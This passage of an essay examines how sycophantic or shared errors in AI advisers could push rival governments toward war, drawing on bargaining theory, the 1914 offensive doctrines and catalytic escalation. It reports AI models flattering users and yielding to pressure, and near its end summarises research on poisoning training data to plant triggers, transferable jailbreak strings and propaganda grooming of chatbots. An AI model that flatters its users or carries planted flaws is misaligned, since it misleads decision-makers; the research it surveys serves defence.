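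But governments act on estimates of these chances, and the estimates may differ. A insists on at least its own estimate of its chance, minus its costs. B gives up at most its estimate of A's chance, plus B's costs. No settlement exists when

A's estimate of A's chance − B's estimate of A's chance > A's costs + B's costs.

The table applies this to three pairs of advisers. The true chance is 0.5 and the costs are 0.1 each.

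| Estimates of A's chance | A insists on at least | B gives up at most | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advisers say 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A receives 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Both advisers say 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | A receives 0.6 to 0.8 |
| A's adviser says 0.65, B's says 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

In the second row the advisers share an error of 0.20. Their estimates match, so peace is still possible, but B concedes too much. In the third row one sycophantic model overestimates each user's power by 0.15. Each error is smaller than the shared one, but the estimates are 0.30 apart and the two sides' costs of war total only 0.20, so no deal is acceptable to both governments. With these costs, overestimating each side's power by more than 0.10 has the same effect.

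### Errors that are only partly shared

Real advisers would probably share some of their errors and not others. Suppose each adviser's estimate of A's chance has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, plus a fixed bias in favour of the adviser's own government. If the random errors have correlation r, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2 × (1 − r)). The table shows how often the gap would exceed the combined costs of 0.20.

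| Flattery per side | r = 0 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 68% | 83% | 100% |

If a shared model flatters the rivals little or not at all, its correlated errors make peace easier because they keep the two estimates close together. With flattery of 0.15, the average gap is already too wide for a settlement. Random errors sometimes narrow it enough for a deal, but correlation removes that chance.

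### A peace that rests on a mistake

Suppose both governments believe that A's chance of winning is 0.7, and they agree that A will receive 0.7 of the territory and B will keep 0.3. If B alone then learns that the true chance is 0.5, it expects 0.4 from a war (0.5 − 0.1) and would rather fight than keep to the agreement.

B would presumably ask for better terms first. But A still believes the 0.7 estimate and won't take less than 0.6, which is now also the most that B will give, so they can only just agree. When only one side corrects a shared error, the two sides then disagree by the size of that error. If the shared estimate had been 0.75, A would insist on at least 0.65 and no settlement would be possible, because B would still give no more than 0.6.

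B could tell A the truth, but A would have little reason to believe it, because B would gain from making the same claim if it were false. If A alone learns the truth, nothing happens, because A already has a good deal and every reason to keep quiet. The danger therefore arises when B, which the mistake left with a worse deal, learns the truth, perhaps from a new satellite or by installing the next version of the model a few months before A does.

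*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019) presents a model in which either side can start a war, and the two may settle even though each thinks it would do better by fighting. If one side then receives full information, the result is war. The two sides start with opposed beliefs rather than a shared error, so this is only a parallel, but in both cases better information for one government alone makes things worse.

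A shared error can also start a crisis. If A and B each hold half of the territory and the true odds are even, neither can gain by fighting. But if both governments adopt a model that wrongly puts A's chance of winning at 0.7, A will expect a war to be worth 0.6 of the territory and demand more than its half. B believes the same model, so it gives up territory without a fight.

### Do models favour whoever is asking?

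In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Several results described earlier are relevant to it, but they concern blame, atrocities and policy advice, not the odds of winning a war.

*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* provides the clearest evidence that users can push a model into false statements. Most of the models tested became less reliable about documented atrocities when users pressed them for a particular slant. A staff that asks "How do we win this quickly?" may be applying similar pressure, though the test did not include questions about military strength.

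The language of a question might also shift answers towards the user's side. In Chupilkin's study, models were less pro-Ukrainian in Russian than in Ukrainian, so Russian and Ukrainian staffs asking in their own languages would get answers slightly closer to their own governments' views. But ratings in Mandarin were almost the same as in Russian, so the difference may have little to do with the user being Russian. The difference between Russian and Ukrainian was also smaller than the answers' shared lean towards Ukraine.

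Other results are evidence against flattery. In the CSIS tests, the models gave Western powers more escalatory advice than they gave China and Russia, whereas a model that simply favoured its user would have treated all countries alike. In *PowerBench*, swapping the American and Chinese sides of a request hardly changed how often models refused.

Two national models could produce the same opposed errors without flattering their users. Bladon and Bent found that post-training moved Qwen 2.5 towards China's side and three Western models away from it. They didn't test whether a preference about who is right also affects estimates of who is strong. If it does, Beijing and Washington would each get a favourable estimate of their own strength from their own country's model, even if each model gives every user the same answer.

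A direct test would put the same conflict to one model from each side. Researchers would write a few hundred descriptions of disputes, with the forces, geography and allies of both states. They would give each description to the model twice, once with instructions to advise A and once with instructions to advise B, and both times ask for A's chance of winning. Then

user-favouring error = (answer when advising A − answer when advising B) / 2.

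The researchers wouldn't need to know who would win, because A's chance of winning can't depend on who is asking. If the model gives A a 0.58 chance when it advises A and 0.50 when it advises B, its estimates are biased by 0.04 in favor of each side. The 0.08 gap would use up less than half of the 0.20 in the example above. Measuring the shared error is harder because it requires knowing the correct probability. A computer wargame could provide that if the researchers ran each battle thousands of times and counted the victories.

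The researchers would also have to swap the two states' names and their order, so that a preference for one country or for the first-named side isn't mistaken for flattery. Some prompts should mention that the user's generals are confident, since a real staff's questions often would. Human analysts should take the same test, because officers who work for A may favour A more than the model does. If so, consulting the model could bring the two governments' estimates closer together.

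Even without such a study, a government's staff can ask their own model the question again as if they worked for the rival, and distrust the first answer if the second is very different.

### Would rational governments see through the disagreement?

The arithmetic so far assumes that each government keeps its estimate whatever its rival does. Fey and Ramsay think a rational government would learn from the rival's willingness to fight, and they explain this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays anything.

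A naive Alice plays if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob also plays only on a 4 or more, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only on a 5 or 6, and so should Bob. Then a 5 can at best tie too, so both should play only on a 6. But a 6 can then only tie with another 6, and a tie isn't worth the fee, so neither of them ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism can't cause war under certain conditions. War must require both sides to choose to fight, and either side must be able to choose a negotiated settlement instead. Both must have held the same beliefs before they received any private information, and both must know when war is about to begin. Under these conditions, at least one side would rather negotiate than fight. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, but it can fail if the two sides started with different beliefs.

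A flattering adviser could create that difference. Suppose Alice's adviser tells her that her die is loaded in her favour, and Bob's adviser tells him the same about his. When Bob agrees to play, Alice will think he doesn't know about her die, so she won't take his confidence as a warning. Fey and Ramsay don't discuss AI, so this is an inference, but it suggests their theorem offers little protection against errors that favour the user.

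A shared error is compatible with their theorem, because two governments can start with the same wrong belief. Watching the rival won't correct the error. When B makes concessions, A may take them as independent confirmation that its own chance of winning is 0.7, although B made them because it consulted the same model.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay get peace only by letting one side impose it. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.25, so each expects 0.25 from fighting. The proposed settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would do better by fighting, but in Fey and Ramsay's model A can choose to negotiate, and B must then accept 0.2. This happens even when both sides know everything, so the peace does not depend on optimism. Slantchev and Tarar argue that in a real crisis A can avoid war only by offering B at least what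 B expects from fighting.

Rival states also doubt that the other's readiness to fight is good evidence of its strength. Alice gains nothing by pretending to have a high number, because Bob might accept the game. But a weak government in a crisis may gain a great deal by looking ready for war, because its rival might make concessions. Each side knows this about the other, so neither learns much until one takes a step that really risks war.

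In their own explanation, war comes from a gamble. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong A will accept 0.6 of the territory and a weak A will accept 0.2. If B offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak, but when A is strong it gets a war worth only 0.2 to it. Slantchev and Tarar's formula for the point at which B should stop gambling is

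(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2/3.

B therefore makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that A is strong is below two-thirds. If A turns out to be strong, they fight, even though A would have accepted 0.6 and B would have been better off offering it.

A common adviser may therefore fail to prevent war. If the public evidence gives a 50% chance that A is strong, an accurate model will give B that estimate, and B will make the low offer. An accurate model could prevent the war only if it could identify whether A is strong, and the evidence for that may be in files the model does not have access to. An error could even prevent the war, since B would offer 0.6 if the model wrongly put the chance at 80%.

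In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), one of several replies, Fey and Ramsay object that Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic exactly when B makes the low offer, which makes it true by definition that war requires optimism. They add that only B is uncertain in that model, and that the result no longer holds if A has even a tiny amount of uncertainty about B. They propose a stricter definition, under which mutual optimism in bargaining means that no settlement exists at all, as in the flattery example above.

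In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) drop their earlier assumption that either side can impose peace. In these models, either side can start a war, and one optimistic government is enough to create some risk of it. They compare this with an office that two students share. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is in, the presence of both can't explain the light. They try several definitions of mutual optimism and conclude that it is at best a partial explanation of war.

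The 2019 paper has a stranger example, in which two governments may fight even though each expects to do worse in a war than in a settlement that gives each side half. Each country has a one-third chance of having a secret weakness. A sound country beats a weak one 65% of the time, and evenly matched countries each win 50% of the time. Before considering what its rival will do, a sound country has a 55% chance of winning. It loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.45 to it, less than the 0.5 it would get from the settlement. But if it expects every sound rival to attack anyway, its own decision matters only when the rival is weak. War against a weak rival is worth 0.55 (0.65 − 0.1), so it attacks, and a sound rival attacks for the same reason. If each instead expects the other to hold back, the same two countries stay at peace.

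An adviser could give both governments in this example perfectly accurate odds of winning and still not prevent the war, because they fight due to what each expects the other to do. The adviser's forecasts of the rival's intentions would matter more than its estimate of the rival's strength.

The two camps disagree mainly about what counts as an explanation of war. Fey and Ramsay accept that mutual optimism and war can occur together, and Slantchev and Tarar don't claim that optimism is the only cause. Neither camp gives a government reason to worry less about a model that overstates its relative power. In Fey and Ramsay's later work, one over-optimistic government is already a danger, and a model that overstates each side's power to that side could make both governments over-optimistic.

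### Could AI forecasts narrow the disagreement?

Better forecasts might leave rivals with less to disagree about. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post based on a summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, examines this possibility and reaches a fairly sceptical conclusion. It does cite research that found states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to get into disputes with many casualties. Satellites make armies harder to hide, and a good forecasting model might do the same for less visible strengths such as supply and training.

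But governments want good terms as well as peace, so they have a reason to undermine the forecasts. The post cites a model in which states that start with no military secrets create some, for example by arming unpredictably. According to the post, better prediction should make war less likely between a great power and a small one, but change little between two great powers, because both have the resources to keep secrets. American and Chinese AI advisers would also disagree because each has its own secret data.

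Military AI may give states more to keep secret from each other. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that many of its planned uses depend on stealth and surprise. A government that reveals such a weapon to frighten its rival also helps the rival counter it. Lindsay expects more miscalculation if AI makes armies stronger without making their strength easier to see. A language model trained on published sources would miss these weapons, so two rivals that relied on it would agree on an estimate that leaves out each side's newest forces.

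Lindsay also notes that the bargaining range shrinks if automation lowers the costs of war for both sides. In the example above, cutting each side's costs from 0.1 to 0.05 would halve the largest disagreement that still allows a settlement, from 0.20 to 0.10. Flattery of just over 0.05 per side would then rule out a settlement. But he thinks costless wars are very unlikely, and cites Ukraine, where both sides have used drones in a long war of attrition.

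Rivals could in principle agree to treat one model's estimate as neutral and bargain from it. Each would then gain by bluffing to raise the model's estimate of its strength, for instance by publishing exaggerated accounts of its military exercises. The forum post warns that governments could instead run separate national services and hold on to conflicting evidence, and it compares this with how pandemic models became politicised. A government that disliked the joint estimate could always claim that its own system was more accurate.

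A shared commercial model might still help in a more modest way. B's staff can ask it the questions A's staff would probably ask and get some idea of how confident A has become, which could help B judge whether A is likely to refuse a low offer. The method works poorly if A has added secret documents or trained the model further, and B can't tell from outside whether it has.

Even if governments agree perfectly about their relative power, they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal, which is Fearon's other explanation of war. Suppose both advisers correctly forecast that A's chance of winning is 0.5 this year and will be 0.8 from next year on. The territory yields an income of 1 a year for six years, and a war costs each side a tenth of the income still to come. If B fights now, it can expect 2.4 (half of 6, minus 0.6). If B waits, A might let it have all of this year's income, but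 from next year A can limit B to what it would get from a war, 0.1 a year (0.2 − 0.1). B's total would then be 1.5 (1 + 5 × 0.1), so it does better by fighting now.

Neither state in this example is optimistic or misinformed, and B has a reason to attack because the forecast of A's rise is accurate. A would willingly promise to treat B well later, but B could not enforce the promise. The forum post suggests that AI could make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, which would help with promises about inspections or troop numbers. Monitoring would also let B detect when A had broken its promise about the territory, but by then A would be the stronger side.

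## What did shared military doctrine do before 1914?

Two governments can agree about their relative power and still share a mistake about how wars are won. The best-known case is Europe before the First World War, when the general staffs that drew up war plans for Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all intended to attack. By then machine guns, faster-firing rifles, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans' faith in attack was a principal cause of the war.

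### Four plans to attack

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Russia needed about two months to deploy its whole army, so Alfred von Schlieffen, who became Germany's chief of staff in 1891, wanted to defeat France first. *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (Snyder, 1984) describes the plan Schlieffen had completed by 1905. Most of the German army would take Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris and then move east.

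France planned a moderate counter-attack until 1911, when Joseph Joffre took command of the army and committed it to the offensive. Russia gave up its defensive strategy between 1910 and 1912. Its general staff wanted to attack Germany, while commanders in the Kiev district wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian leader settled the argument, so Russia adopted both offensives and had too few troops for either. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, also planned to attack both Serbia and Russia, with a reserve he could send to either front. In 1914 he sent it towards Serbia and then had to bring much of it back to face the Russians.

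### How the staffs came to agree

Snyder points out that military staffs drew on the same few sources, so when one army adopted a doctrine, officers in several countries read about it. Armies also copied armies they respected. In 1909 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, observed that Russia's enemies were preparing "rapid and decisive blows" and concluded, "We also must follow this example." He took his rivals' choice as a reason to make the same one, though they could have been wrong. Even in small, neutral Belgium, some officers under French influence wanted to attack.

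Recent wars could have corrected the belief in the offensive. European armies sent observers to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, where entrenched troops with modern weapons inflicted terrible losses on attackers. But Japan attacked and won, and many observers concluded that determined infantry could still succeed if their commanders accepted the losses. Schlieffen noticed how strong the defence had been but, according to Snyder, decided that attackers would simply have to try harder.

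Some of the arguments for attack were plainly bad. Van Evera quotes a calculation by Ferdinand Foch, a French military theorist who later commanded the Allied armies. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch concluded that better guns favour the attacker. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation leaves out that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders may be in a trench.

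Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier in the Russian Empire, predicted in a long study published in 1898 that entrenched riflemen would stop frontal attacks and that a war between great powers would become a stalemate that exhausted their economies. He expected "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations" (quoted in Morgan-Owen, 2025, *Imagined War*). Schlieffen's war games also showed that France could defeat a German offensive by moving troops on its railways. The staffs therefore had good evidence against their plans, some of it from their own work.

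### The first months of the war

All four offensives failed. The French attacks broke down within weeks. By the usual estimates, about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone, and France had more than 300,000 men killed, wounded or missing by the end of September. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war. Joffre then moved troops by rail to meet the German advance, much as the war games had suggested he could, and stopped it at the Marne in September.

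In the east, the Germans surrounded a Russian army at Tannenberg in late August and took about 90,000 prisoners. Austria-Hungary's first invasion of Serbia collapsed, and by mid-September the empire had lost roughly 400,000 men fighting Russia in Galicia, including about 100,000 taken prisoner. By the end of the year, trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea.

The losses show that the staffs had overrated attack, but not that this mistake caused the war, which had begun before anyone could test the plans.

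### Why armies preferred to attack

Snyder traces the preference for attack to the armies' own interests. An attacking army chooses the time and place, so its planners have less to improvise. Attack also leaves diplomats a smaller role, and the promise of a short, decisive war raises an army's prestige. These interests had the most influence where civilians had little control over the army, or where soldiers and politicians distrusted each other.

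The French army wanted conscripts to serve longer. Politicians on the left preferred shorter service and a larger role for reservists, partly because they feared a professional army that might turn against the republic. Both sides accepted that short-service troops were fit only for defence, so officers who wanted longer service had a reason to favour attack. Joffre used the case for the offensive to help remove his predecessor, Victor Michel, who had proposed using reservists to help hold a defensive line along the Belgian border. In 1913 France restored three-year service.

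The German staff's interest affected how it used evidence. War games from around 1900 had shown that even a small German force could hold off a French attack. That result supported a defensive strategy in the west, which would have undermined Schlieffen's plan. In later games, according to Snyder, the staff reduced the German defenders to an unrealistic number and added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attacking side. The games then showed that defence would fail.

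If Snyder is right, the staffs might have reached similar doctrines without reading the same books, because each had its own reasons to favor attack. Errors that language models share might likewise have arisen separately rather than from a common source.

### How the belief raised the risk of war

Van Evera argues that when leaders think attack is easy, they pursue more aggressive policies, take greater diplomatic risks, keep more secrets and fear delay. During the July 1914 crisis, Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, told Austria-Hungary that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

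Some leaders also thought a rival could mobilise (call up and assemble its army) unnoticed. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia without Russian intelligence detecting it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared Germany would do the same, and he hoped to keep Russia's own general mobilisation secret. It was not secret for long, because red posters announced it and the German ambassador brought one to Sazonov's ministry the morning after it was ordered.

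Van Evera estimates that governments detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one or two days. Moving first could therefore gain a state two to four days at most. Many leaders thought a delay of about that length was dangerous, so fear of being late probably helped persuade Russia and France to begin mobilising. Germany's war plan required it to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège almost immediately, so German mobilisation meant war.

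Snyder doubts that armies thought a day or two could decide the war. They assembled their troops well behind the border so that a surprise attack couldn't overwhelm them, and they didn't all rush to mobilise when Austria-Hungary sent its ultimatum to Serbia. He makes a partial exception for Russia, which worried that Germany would strike France before Russia could help. Van Evera is also cautious, calling the war "in some modest measure preemptive", meaning that fear of the other side moving first was one of its causes.

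### The first-strike condition

Fearon explains the danger by comparing states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

States have the same problem if attacking first improves their chance of winning by enough. A settlement must then give each side at least as much as it would expect from a surprise attack. Such a settlement exists only if

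A's chance of winning if A strikes first − A's chance of winning if B strikes first < A's costs + B's costs.

The left side is the advantage of striking first. The table applies this condition to two evenly matched states, as in the earlier bargaining examples. The true advantage is 0.05, and the true cost of war to each side is 0.1. The numbers are invented and don't describe 1914.

| What the governments believe | A insists on at least | B gives up at most | Possible settlements |
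|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the truth | 0.425 | 0.575 | A receives 0.425 to 0.575 |
| Only A thinks the advantage is 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.575 | A receives 0.55 to 0.575 |
| Both think the advantage is 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| Both think war costs each side 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.495 | None |

When both governments overestimate A's power, the bargaining range moves but stays equally wide. When both overestimate the advantage of striking first, the range shrinks from both ends, because A demands more and B offers less. In the table, peace holds if only A makes this second mistake but not if both governments do, even though they then agree about everything.

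A shared underestimate of the costs of war has a similar effect, because each side then thinks it has less to lose by fighting. Two modest mistakes can also rule out a settlement together when either alone would leave room for one. For example, if both governments think the advantage is 0.12 and the costs are 0.05 each, no settlement exists, because the advantage exceeds the combined costs of 0.10.

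Not every so-called offensive advantage has this effect. Some weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely without improving the attacker's odds. Fearon points out that such weapons may make the states most concerned with survival more reluctant to fight.

He also doubts that any government in 1914 thought the advantage was large enough to rule out every settlement. The powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July, and leaders began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. Even then they saw political disadvantages in attacking first, since it would make them look like the aggressor. He thinks it more plausible that belief in the advantage narrowed the range of settlements, so that relatively few threats and military preparations were enough to commit both sides to war.

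### Did leaders expect a short, cheap war?

The claim that leaders underestimated the costs of war has held up worst. *The New History of World War I* (Lieber 2007) argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, not out of fear that their enemies would move first, and that they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

Other historians support at least part of this. Schlieffen thought Germany could beat France within weeks, but Moltke became convinced that the war would be long however the plan turned out, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. He decided not to invade the Netherlands, so that Germany could keep importing supplies through a neutral country in a long war. Morgan-Owen finds no consensus among military or political leaders on any side that the war would be short.

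Much of the evidence for the older view comes from public statements. Van Evera cites the Kaiser's promise to departing troops that they would be home "before the leaves have fallen from the trees". But a ruler sending soldiers to war has good reason to sound confident, so his promise is weak evidence of what the planners expected. According to Morgan-Owen, people in Britain began to talk of the war being "over by Christmas" as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

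An accurate fear of a long war could strengthen the case for attack. German planners knew that their enemies had more people and larger economies, so they sought to win before those resources mattered. In Fearon's terms, they may have believed that striking first would reduce Germany's losses. That belief narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, though Fearon shows that it doesn't create the gunslingers' problem.

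Morgan-Owen also gives a more sensible reason for the French and Russian plans. If either ally had stayed on the defensive, Germany could have concentrated its army against the other. Joffre therefore attacked partly to keep German troops in the west while Russia invaded East Prussia, and didn't expect his first battles to win the war. But his plan still depended on his army being able to sustain the attacks, and the losses of August suggest that he misjudged how many casualties they would bring.

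### Political aims and shifting power

Some accounts treat German ambition as the main cause of the war. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the view that German leaders decided on war at a meeting on 8 December 1912, a year and a half before the July 1914 crisis. At that meeting, Moltke called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". If Germany wanted war for what it could win, its decision can be explained without a mistaken doctrine. Van Evera replies that the ambition itself depended on the doctrine, because Germans thought they needed an empire for their security and could conquer one easily. Lieber's evidence that German leaders expected a long and bloody war weakens the claim that they thought conquest would be easy.

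The growth of Russian power is another explanation. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40%, and German leaders feared they could not win a war after about 1917. Van Evera treats this fear as another result of the faith in attack, because a larger neighbouring army is more frightening if attack is easy. But a declining state may also fight because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger, as in the six-year example at the end of the previous section. Germany could have had this motive even if everyone had understood the strength of defence. Fearon thinks the motive made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since German leaders still hoped in July that Russia would back down.

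In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) asks why all the continental great powers thought 1914 was a good year for war, when they could hardly all have been right. According to a summary by SIWPS, his answer is that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each government's calculations. The governments could therefore have had different reasons for fighting even though their armies had similar doctrines.

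Given these objections, faith in attack looks like one cause among several. The four staffs did share it, and their plans did make mobilisation more dangerous. The fear of being late is better supported for Russia and France than for Germany, where Lieber rejects it. There is little evidence that the planners shared a belief that war would bring few losses, so the last row of the table describes a real danger that 1914 does not clearly illustrate.

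### What carries over to AI advisers

The staffs read common texts and imitated one another, which closely parallels developers' use of overlapping training data and distillation, though this comparison is an inference. If a model had been trained in 1913 on published military writing, its training data would have included Bloch's work, but far more by officers who believed in attack. The model would probably have recommended attack to Berlin, Paris and St Petersburg.

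The five models' shared misreading of the American build-up before the Iran war suggests that the habit of reading evidence one way may carry over too. Such a shared habit would be most dangerous if it concerned the advantage of striking first. Suppose two rivals' advisers learned from the same articles that the side that first disables the other's satellites will almost certainly win. If the articles exaggerate, each government will overestimate what it could gain from a surprise attack and will fear one more than it should.

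Language models don't have the armies' interest in attacking, because they don't need longer conscription, larger budgets or more prestige. When models escalate in simulated crises, they must do so for another reason. But armed forces that do have these interests wrote some of the models' training text, so a model could repeat an army's arguments for attack without having the same motives.

The people who consult the model may also have such interests. The German staff had to change the forces in its war games to get the result it wanted, while a staff that runs games with a language model can get its preferred result by editing a sentence in the prompt. An outside reviewer could check for this by restoring the original forces and running the game again.

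## Could a third party exploit a flaw that both sides' advisers share?

A third party that would gain from a war between two rivals might try to lead both into the same mistake. Strategists call it catalytic escalation when a third party deliberately sets off or worsens a conflict between two states. Shared mistakes can also arise without anyone planning them, as did the faith in attack that Europe's general staffs held before 1914.

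### Catalytic war before AI

James Johnson explains in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that Cold War strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this "catalytic nuclear war" because a chemical catalyst sets off a reaction and comes through it unchanged. No such war happened. Johnson (2021) notes in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many people considered the idea unworkable.

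The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" for a different strategy, in which a state tries to make a superpower intervene on its behalf, according to an Arms Control Association review of his book. Narang writes in *Posturing for Peace* (2010) that Pakistan had a catalytic posture until 1998. He also gives South Africa under apartheid as an example.

*Apartheid and Aggression*, a chapter based partly on interviews with former South African officials, describes South Africa's plan to use a nuclear device to gain Western support. South Africa was fighting Soviet-armed Angolan and Cuban forces, and it feared that Soviet reinforcements would overwhelm its army. In late 1979 it secretly acquired a nuclear device. If the war went badly enough, it would threaten to test the device. According to Jeremy Shearar, a former ambassador, the reasoning was that Western governments would want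 to prevent the test and would pledge their support in return. A crude device was enough because South Africa didn't have to be able to deliver it to a target.

Some former officials deny that the programme had any strategic purpose. One called the idea that it could bring political leverage "completely cock-eyed". The chapter rejects their account and cites most scholars of the programme in support. South Africa never carried out the threat, so nobody knows whether Washington would have responded with help or punishment.

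South Africa wanted American protection, not a war between the superpowers, and its plan worked only if the Americans knew who was making the threat. A third party that tricks two rivals into fighting needs to stay hidden. But both strategies depend on correctly predicting the reactions of much stronger governments.

### From bombs to false information

Much of the doubt about catalytic war came from the difficulty of getting a nuclear weapon. Johnson argues that a third party no longer needs one, because it can manipulate the information that nuclear-armed states rely on. It could target both states and make each blame the other, which he calls a "double-sided catalytic attack".

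False information has led to a nuclear threat before. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as false. There is no sign that the website's operators wanted a war, and no AI adviser was involved.

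Johnson's scenarios in which a catalytic war breaks out are fictional. He published his journal article nearly two years before ChatGPT's launch, and he focuses mostly on cyberattacks, faked videos and social media. Applying his argument to two governments that consult similar language models is an inference.

Suppose a fire sinks a ferry in the waters between states A and B. A third party spreads false accounts of a missile strike, and both governments' advisers find them and conclude that a missile sank the ferry. Neither government has another source that reports the fire, so each suspects the other and puts its navy on alert. Each adviser then treats the rival's alert as a sign of guilt.

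| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Misleading material reaches both advisers | Demonstrated for public chatbots from several companies, but not for government systems |
| Both advisers misread the event because of it | Demonstrated for some false news stories, though researchers dispute how often it happens |
| Each side takes the other's reaction as confirmation | Plausible, but described only in fictional scenarios for AI advisers |
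| Neither side has an independent reading | Conjecture, and unlikely for states with large intelligence services |

No experiment has tested the whole chain. The evidence on the first two steps covers two ways to influence an adviser, through the text a developer trains the model on and through the documents the model finds when someone asks it a question.

### Planted training data

Anyone can publish text on the web, but earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to affect the model. That would make large models hard to attack, because developers train them on far more text.

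Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to try to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

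Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data. Planting 100 documents didn't work reliably for any model. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the planted text was meant to switch a model from English to German, and when they planted examples at a later stage of training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching effect.

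The finding removes one reason to expect that planted text would affect only the smaller of two rivals' models. If both developers collected the same 250 pages, both models might pick up the same flaw, even if one had trained on far more data. Nobody has tested this with models from two different developers.

In a crisis, a believable false account of a rival's actions would be more dangerous than gibberish, which staff would notice at once. It is probably also harder to plant, because it has to compete with accurate text on the subject in the model's training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to planting a false account by replacing 0.001% of a model's training data with false claims about vaccines. This increased the model's harmful answers by about 5%, a real effect but a much weaker one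 than making a model reliably produce gibberish on cue.

Anthropic also acknowledges in its summary of the study with Souly that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models, and that earlier work found more complex behaviours harder to plant. An attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's training data at all. The effect then has to survive post-training and any defences the developer adds.

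### Weaknesses that several models share

Some weaknesses carry over between model families. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. They then tried the strings on other companies' models, without access to those models' parameters. The strings worked on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% of requests to GPT-4, but only 2% of requests to Claude 2.

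Zou and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may arise because Vicuna, one of the open-weight models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The strings worked best on OpenAI's models. If they are right, distillation can pass on weaknesses as well as knowledge and style. That would matter for Chinese models distilled from American ones, though the suggestion is untested and the models in the experiment are now old. The experiment also tested whether the strings could defeat a model's refusals, not whether they could make it treat a false report of a missile strike as true.

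Hidden tendencies seem to spread less widely. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, they generally passed only between models built on the same base model. Two small rival states that both build on the same release of Qwen would therefore be more exposed than Washington and Beijing.

### The dispute over Russian propaganda

The best-known claim that a government has influenced many chatbots at once concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and seemed to be aiming them at AI models more than at human readers. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer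 in 18%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures. In tests of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. Most of those references came in answers to questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources they could find when reliable ones were scarce, and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

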